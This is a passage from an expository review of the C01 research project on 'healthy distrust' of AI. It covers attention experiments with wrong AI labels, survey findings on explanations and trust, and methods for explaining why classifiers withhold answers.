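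Such an effect is small. According to the formula, if the probe leads by 20 milliseconds and receives half the attention, a participant with a capacity of 112 Hz judges the order correctly 83.7% of the time, and one with a capacity of 106 Hz does so 82.7% of the time. The experiment had at least 28 trials per interval for each kind of pair. Over 28 trials, the difference would be about a third of a correct answer per participant.

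The direction of the change also fits poorly with the original definition of healthy distrust. *Assessing visual attention when distrusting AI decisions*, an early conference abstract by Peters that set out the plan for this research, defined it as a temporary state of "increased attention and vigilance" towards a possibly inadequate decision. If wrong labels changed capacity at all, they lowered it. A drop could still be a sign that participants had noticed the error and were preparing for a more demanding answer. In that case, people whose capacity fell more might have been better at judging the labels, but the researchers found no such relationship (r = 0.04).

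That missing correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because estimates of one person's capacity are imprecise. In simulations of flicker judgements, Biermeier and Scharlau's *A hard look at TVA's promises* found that the estimate for a single participant missed the true value by 7.6 Hz on average, more than the whole effect of the wrong labels. Errors this large could hide a real relationship. They would also make capacity a poor indicator of whether a particular user has doubts.

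The high capacities made the problem worse. Banh and Scharlau (2025), in *Intra-individual variability in TVA attentional capacity and weight distribution*, found that estimates become less certain as capacity rises. People with high capacity make few mistakes, so each mistake changes the estimate a lot. When Peters, Biermeier and Scharlau calculated how many participants they needed, they assumed capacities of 50 and 60 Hz and a w of 0.6 for the errors. They planned for larger effects than they found and for lower capacities, which the method estimates more precisely.

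In a quarter of the trials, participants could postpone their judgement of a label and see the form again later, much like the pause that Mayo's evaluative mindset calls for. The researchers also expected this option to improve performance, but the hypothesis went untested because only 12 participants ever used the option, on average about 10 times in 420 opportunities. In his thesis, Peters concedes that adding it to an already long and complicated experiment was probably too ambitious, and that it should have had its own experiment.

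### Was it a test of distrust?

Participants knew that the labels did not come from an AI. Many people in the volunteer pool had taken part in earlier studies that passed off invented advice as real, so the researchers doubted that they could convince them again and asked them to imagine an AI instead. The researchers consider the lack of a real AI less important for studying attention than for studying trust, since a wrong label should stand out whoever produced it. That is plausible, but it means that the experiment tested how people react to a label that doesn't fit, whether or not they distrust its source. Participants rated their trust and distrust six times, but the researchers did not analyse those ratings in the paper, so it does not show whether people who reported more distrust also attended differently.

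Participants also had little reason to rely on the labels. The three kinds of pair were equally common, so half of all labels were wrong, and sorting the forms into two types by coin flip would have been just as accurate. Errors were therefore hardly surprising, and people might react differently to a rare error by a system that is usually right.

Only people who had sorted at least 80% of the forms correctly in a practice block could take part in the main experiment, because it needed participants who could tell right labels from wrong ones. The researchers acknowledge that this limits how far the results generalise. It also moved the experiment away from the problem that motivated it, because people who have learned a rule that settles almost every case can check the label against that rule. They are more like users who don't need AI than users who have only a vague sense that something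 is wrong.

In his thesis, Peters raises a more basic doubt about the method. Researchers developed the method mainly to study simple visual changes, such as making one item more conspicuous. Whether a label is wrong depends on a combination of features, which may affect early attention too little for the method to detect. Participants may also have treated the flickers and the labels as separate tasks, since they could judge the flickers without considering the labels.

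Other experiments show that the method can detect more than simple visual changes. In *Benefiting from binary negations?*, Banh, Tünnermann and colleagues (2024) told participants which coloured item to attend to, either directly ("now red") or by negation ("not green"). Negation lowered capacity from 36 to 29 Hz in one experiment and from 54 to 45 Hz in another, a loss of nearly a fifth each time, compared with about a twentieth for the wrong labels. In *Self-association enhances early attentional selection through automatic prioritization of socially salient signals*, Scheller, Tünnermann and colleagues (2026) had participants learn that one shape stood for themselves and another for a stranger. This arbitrary association gave the participant's own shape an advantage in processing.

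In that experiment, however, a given shape always had the same meaning. In the experiment with AI labels, the same shape could be correctly labelled in one block and wrongly labelled in the next, so participants could not learn to associate any visible feature with errors. Peters, Biermeier and Scharlau propose a version in which the supposed AI makes mistakes only on a certain subtype of shape. Once participants had learned the pattern, those shapes might attract more attention. This version would also be closer to the researchers' description of a good user as someone who has learned where a system tends to fail.

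The researchers conclude that visual attention is of "limited" use as an indicator of healthy distrust. They rule out w as an indicator in the situation they tested. Capacity (C) could serve as one only if other experiments replicated the reduction and showed that it helps people judge the advice. The researchers recommend combining several measures and mention decision times and mouse movements as possible additions, although these lack the formal theory behind C and w. Peters goes further in the thesis and says that this method may never produce more convincing results.

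## Explanations that show where a model is unreliable

An explanation concerns a single output, unlike a general warning, so it might give a user a reason to doubt that output but not the next one. C01 planned to study this from the start. Bielefeld University's *Healthy distrust in explanations and AI* describes the first phase as investigating whether and how explainable machine learning can strengthen a person's critical attitude towards AI.

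### Reasons to trust and reasons to distrust

Researchers who develop XAI methods often assume that people will trust a system more if it explains its outputs. In 2021 Kästner and colleagues called this the explainability–trust hypothesis and described the evidence as mixed. Explanations raised trust in some experiments, made no difference in others, and lowered it in a few. Kästner and colleagues also noted a more cautious form of the hypothesis, in which explanations raise appropriate trust.

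Peters and Visser object that the plain form covers only half of what an explanation can do. Suppose the dermatologist's system labels a mole "benign" and adds a heatmap. If the heatmap highlights the mole's border, the doctor has a reason to accept the label, but if it highlights a ruler lying beside the mole, she has a reason to reject the label and her trust should fall. Peters and Visser find both uses in "Why Should I Trust You?": Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier, the 2016 paper that introduced LIME, a popular method for explaining single predictions. It shows how an explanation can expose a prediction that rests on a wrong causal relation, but it describes the general benefit of explanations as "getting humans to trust and use machine learning effectively".

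Lower trust can therefore be a good result, as Peters writes in his thesis. This makes the cautious form harder to test than the plain one, because researchers need to know whether the output deserved trust. One explanation may also give reasons for both trust and distrust, for instance when the heatmap highlights both the mole and the ruler. Separate scores for trust and distrust would distinguish the two reactions but would not show whether either was justified.

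### What studies of explanations have measured

*Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (Visser, Peters and colleagues, 2023) surveys 60 empirical papers on how AI systems and their explanations affect users' trust. A revised version, which Visser and colleagues describe as a "focused study" of the literature, appeared in a journal in 2025. The 2023 preprint gives no search terms or inclusion criteria, so it is hard to judge how representative the 60 papers are.

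For each paper, Visser and colleagues recorded the domain, the AI system, the information that users saw, how the researchers measured trust, and the effect they reported. They counted any descriptive information about a model as an explanation, including its accuracy or an estimate of its uncertainty. Many of the studies used invented outputs, as C01's own experiments did. Thirty-one papers did not target a particular type of user. Among papers that named a domain, entertainment was the most common with eight papers, compared with four for medicine, although a bad film recommendation carries little of the risk that C01's definition of trust requires.

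The preprint's appendix lists 64 effects on trust, which divide as follows:

| Reported effect on trust | In what people said | In what people did |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 23 | 11 |
| Mixed or inconclusive | 12 | 4 |
| None | 3 | 7 |
| Negative | 3 | 1 |

These results appear to give moderate support to the plain form of the hypothesis, but nine of the papers varied the accuracy of the model, so some of the positive effects may only mean that people trusted a better model more. One positive effect comes from a 2019 experiment with "placebic" explanations, which look like explanations but contain no real information. Visser and colleagues list it as "positive (but not fully desired)". In three papers, people reported more trust but did not rely on the system any more than before.

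A 2022 experiment by Wang and Yin comes closer to what the cautious form requires. They knew when their model was right, so they could measure appropriate trust, overtrust and undertrust separately. When they showed people which features mattered most to the model, appropriate trust rose slightly and undertrust fell, but overtrust also rose slightly. With a single trust score, the rise in overtrust would have looked like part of the benefit.

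Whether people can use an explanation also seems to depend on their knowledge of the subject. In a 2020 study that the survey covers, experts used a model's explanations to adjust their view of it, while novices relied on the model too much because they could not detect its errors. This fits the suspicion that participants in C01's experiment on sceptical instructions lacked the knowledge to use their scepticism.

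Visser and colleagues recommend validated questionnaires that score trust and distrust separately, rather than questions that researchers make up themselves. C01's later experiments also measured the two separately, but with single questions, because Peters did not want to interrupt participants repeatedly with a long questionnaire.

The stated aim of such research has changed quickly. Peters reports that, among the papers covered by the 2025 version, only half of those from before 2024 aimed at appropriate trust, while all but one of those from 2024 did. Measurement lags behind this aim, since a review by Mehrotra and colleagues (2024) found that only 14% of studies on appropriate trust considered distrust.

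### Explaining why a classifier gives no answer

C01's computer scientists worked on explanations of why a model is uncertain. A classifier normally labels every input, however strange. A reject option adds a measure of certainty, r(x), for each input x, and a threshold θ. If r(x) < θ, the system withholds the label and reports that it has no answer. A spam filter with a reject option could delete messages that are almost certainly malicious, deliver the harmless ones, and pass the doubtful ones to a person with a warning. Knowing why the filter could not decide would help that person.

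C01's first proposal covered one family of classifiers, learning vector quantization models, which store typical examples of each class and compare new cases with them. *Explaining Reject Options of Learning Vector Quantization Classifiers* (Artelt, Brinkrolf and colleagues, 2022) explains why a model declined to answer by giving a counterfactual, a small change to the input that would have led the model to answer.

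Artelt, Visser and Hammer (2023), in *I do not know! but why?*, extended the idea to any classifier and any reject option. Besides counterfactuals, they use semifactuals, which describe a change that would not alter the rejection. For example, the system would still give no answer even if the mole were two millimetres wider. The explanations come from a simple model that approximates the reject option for cases similar to the one being explained. They had already described this approach in *Model Agnostic Local Explanations of Reject* (2022).

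In the 2022 paper they measured certainty with conformal prediction, a method that compares a new case with cases whose correct labels are known. For each possible label, they computed how badly the label fits:

α = (highest probability of any other label) − (probability of this label)

Suppose the dermatologist's classifier gives a mole a 55% probability of being benign and a 45% probability of being malignant. Then α is −0.10 for "benign" and 0.10 for "malignant". The developers have also computed α for the correct label of each of 99 moles with known diagnoses. If six of the 99 have an α of −0.10 or more, the score for "benign" is 6/(99 + 1) = 0.06. If four have an α of 0.10 or more, the score for "malignant" is 0.04. The certainty r(x) is the higher of the two scores, 0.06. With a threshold of 0.10, the system gives no answer.

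To explain this, a program generates many slightly altered versions of the case, say 200, and records which ones the system rejects. It then fits a small decision tree to the results. Suppose one feature is the photograph's sharpness, on a scale from 0 to 1, and this photograph scores 0.30. If the tree rejects versions below 0.45 and accepts the others, the counterfactual is that the system would have given an answer at a sharpness of 0.45. This gives the doctor a reason to take another photograph. The program could instead show her which features the tree relied on most. The program only needs to submit inputs to the classifier and see the outputs, so it works without access to the classifier's internals.

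The counterfactual shows how to get an answer from the system, but not necessarily a correct one. This measure of certainty also depends entirely on the classifier's own probabilities. If the classifier gives a melanoma a 99% probability of being benign, α is −0.98. Almost all of the 99 known moles will have an α at least that high, so the label passes easily. The reject option therefore catches the classifier's low-confidence errors but misses its high-confidence ones. The doctor gets no explanation of doubt for those high-confidence errors, and seeing the system withhold some answers might even make her less watchful about the rest.

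### Tests on data

Artelt, Visser and Hammer tested the 2022 method on four data sets, one about wine and three from medicine, with three types of classifier. They first checked whether the decision tree agreed with the system that the original case should be rejected. In 10 of the 12 combinations of data set and classifier, the tree agreed at least 78% of the time. On data from 118 patients with suspected liver fibrosis, agreement was 50% with one classifier and 31% with another. A tree that would have accepted a case cannot explain why the system rejected it, so most explanations with the second of these classifiers had little to do with the actual rejection.

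The explanations were short. Counterfactuals changed about one feature on average, and the lists of important features contained one to five. In two combinations, counterfactuals changed less than one feature on average, so some changed nothing.

A further test showed that the short explanations often left out features that had caused a rejection. The researchers added random noise to 30% of the features and looked only at cases that the system rejected because of it, so they knew which features were responsible. Averaged over the 12 combinations, the lists of important features included 46% of the noisy features and the counterfactuals 31%. The lowest figure was 4%, for counterfactuals on the fibrosis data. Some omissions were unavoidable, because the breast cancer data, for example, have 30 features, so the noise affected about nine of them, and an explanation that names one or two must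 leave out the rest. But the researchers also found the decision tree too insensitive to the noise. So a doctor who learned that her photograph was not sharp enough could not conclude that nothing else was wrong.

Artelt and Hammer, two of the three researchers, criticise the approach themselves in *Even if* (2022). They point out that a local imitation may miss part of what the original system does, and that a decision tree is not always easy to interpret. They propose a varied set of semifactuals instead. Others have since taken different approaches. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026), which cites this work, covers only linear models and looks for the smallest set of feature values that is enough to produce the output. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025) objects that existing reject options are based only on the quality of the prediction, and proposes that a system should also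 decline when it would have to give a poor explanation. That proposal fits C01's original title, which referred to healthy distrust in explanations as well as in AI.

A model may also be unreliable on inputs that differ from the rest of the data. C01's publication list, Paderborn University's *Gesundes Misstrauen in Erklärungen*, includes a 2025 conference paper by Visser, Fumagalli, Hüllermeier and Hammer on explaining such outliers with an isolation forest and Shapley interactions. An isolation forest repeatedly splits the data at random and treats a case as unusual if a few splits isolate it. Shapley interactions divide a score among individual features and combinations of features. Combinations matter because a height of 1.80 metres and an age of six are each ordinary, but a six-year-old of that height is unusual.

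There is no sign that C01 tested any of these explanations on people. In the 2022 paper, Artelt and colleagues write that it remains unclear whether their explanations are useful to humans, and they leave a user study to future work. The abstract of the 2023 paper mentions an empirical evaluation but no users, and no title on the publication list mentions a user study. In C01's two main sets of experiments with people, participants saw labels without any explanation. The first phase thus developed explanations of doubt and ran experiments on doubt separately. Peters suggests in his thesis that researchers could compare explanation methods using his two-session design, in which people decide first alone and then with advice.

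### Perplexing explanations

The second phase is supposed to bring explanations and users together. Paderborn University's *Explanations for healthy distrust in large language models* reports that distrust proved difficult to foster in the first phase, as the failed sceptical instruction had shown. It announces interventions for academic writing with language models, based on "a novel type of perplexing explanations", and a tool that generates such explanations automatically to support "human agency".

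The description does not define "perplexing" or give an example. Presumably such an explanation would make a writer doubt a generated passage they are about to accept, supplying the reasons for distrust that Peters and Visser found neglected. If it raised doubt about every passage, though, it would have the same weakness as a general warning. It would have to be more perplexing when the passage is faulty, which a program can only arrange if it has some indication of where the faults are.

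The methods from the first phase are only partly suited to this. They vary a fixed list of features, such as diameter or sharpness, to explain why a classifier withheld a label. A paragraph of an essay has no such list, and a language model does not choose between two labels. Wrong outputs are also harder to define. An invented reference is plainly wrong, but whether a student should accept a smoother sentence or a weaker argument depends on what the assignment is for. Peters's measure of appropriate reliance requires known right answers, which he concedes are often missing in realistic applications.

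In academic writing, people doubt whether to use AI at all, as well as whether its outputs are reliable. Peters mentions a 2025 preprint by Kosmyna and colleagues, in which university students who wrote essays with language models did worse on several measures than students who used search engines or no tools. A student could carefully check every generated sentence and still learn less than by writing it, and an explanation of the sentence would not address that concern.

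C01 members Paaßen and Scharlau (2026) apply the idea of healthy distrust to university teaching with agentic AI, meaning systems that can carry out multi-step tasks on their own. They wrote the discussion paper, *Gesundes Misstrauen gegenüber agentischen KI-Systemen in der Hochschullehre*, for the Hochschulforum Digitalisierung, a German forum on digital higher education. The publication list also includes a 2026 preprint by Scharlau and four other researchers, *When prediction replaces explanation*, about a threat to psychological science.
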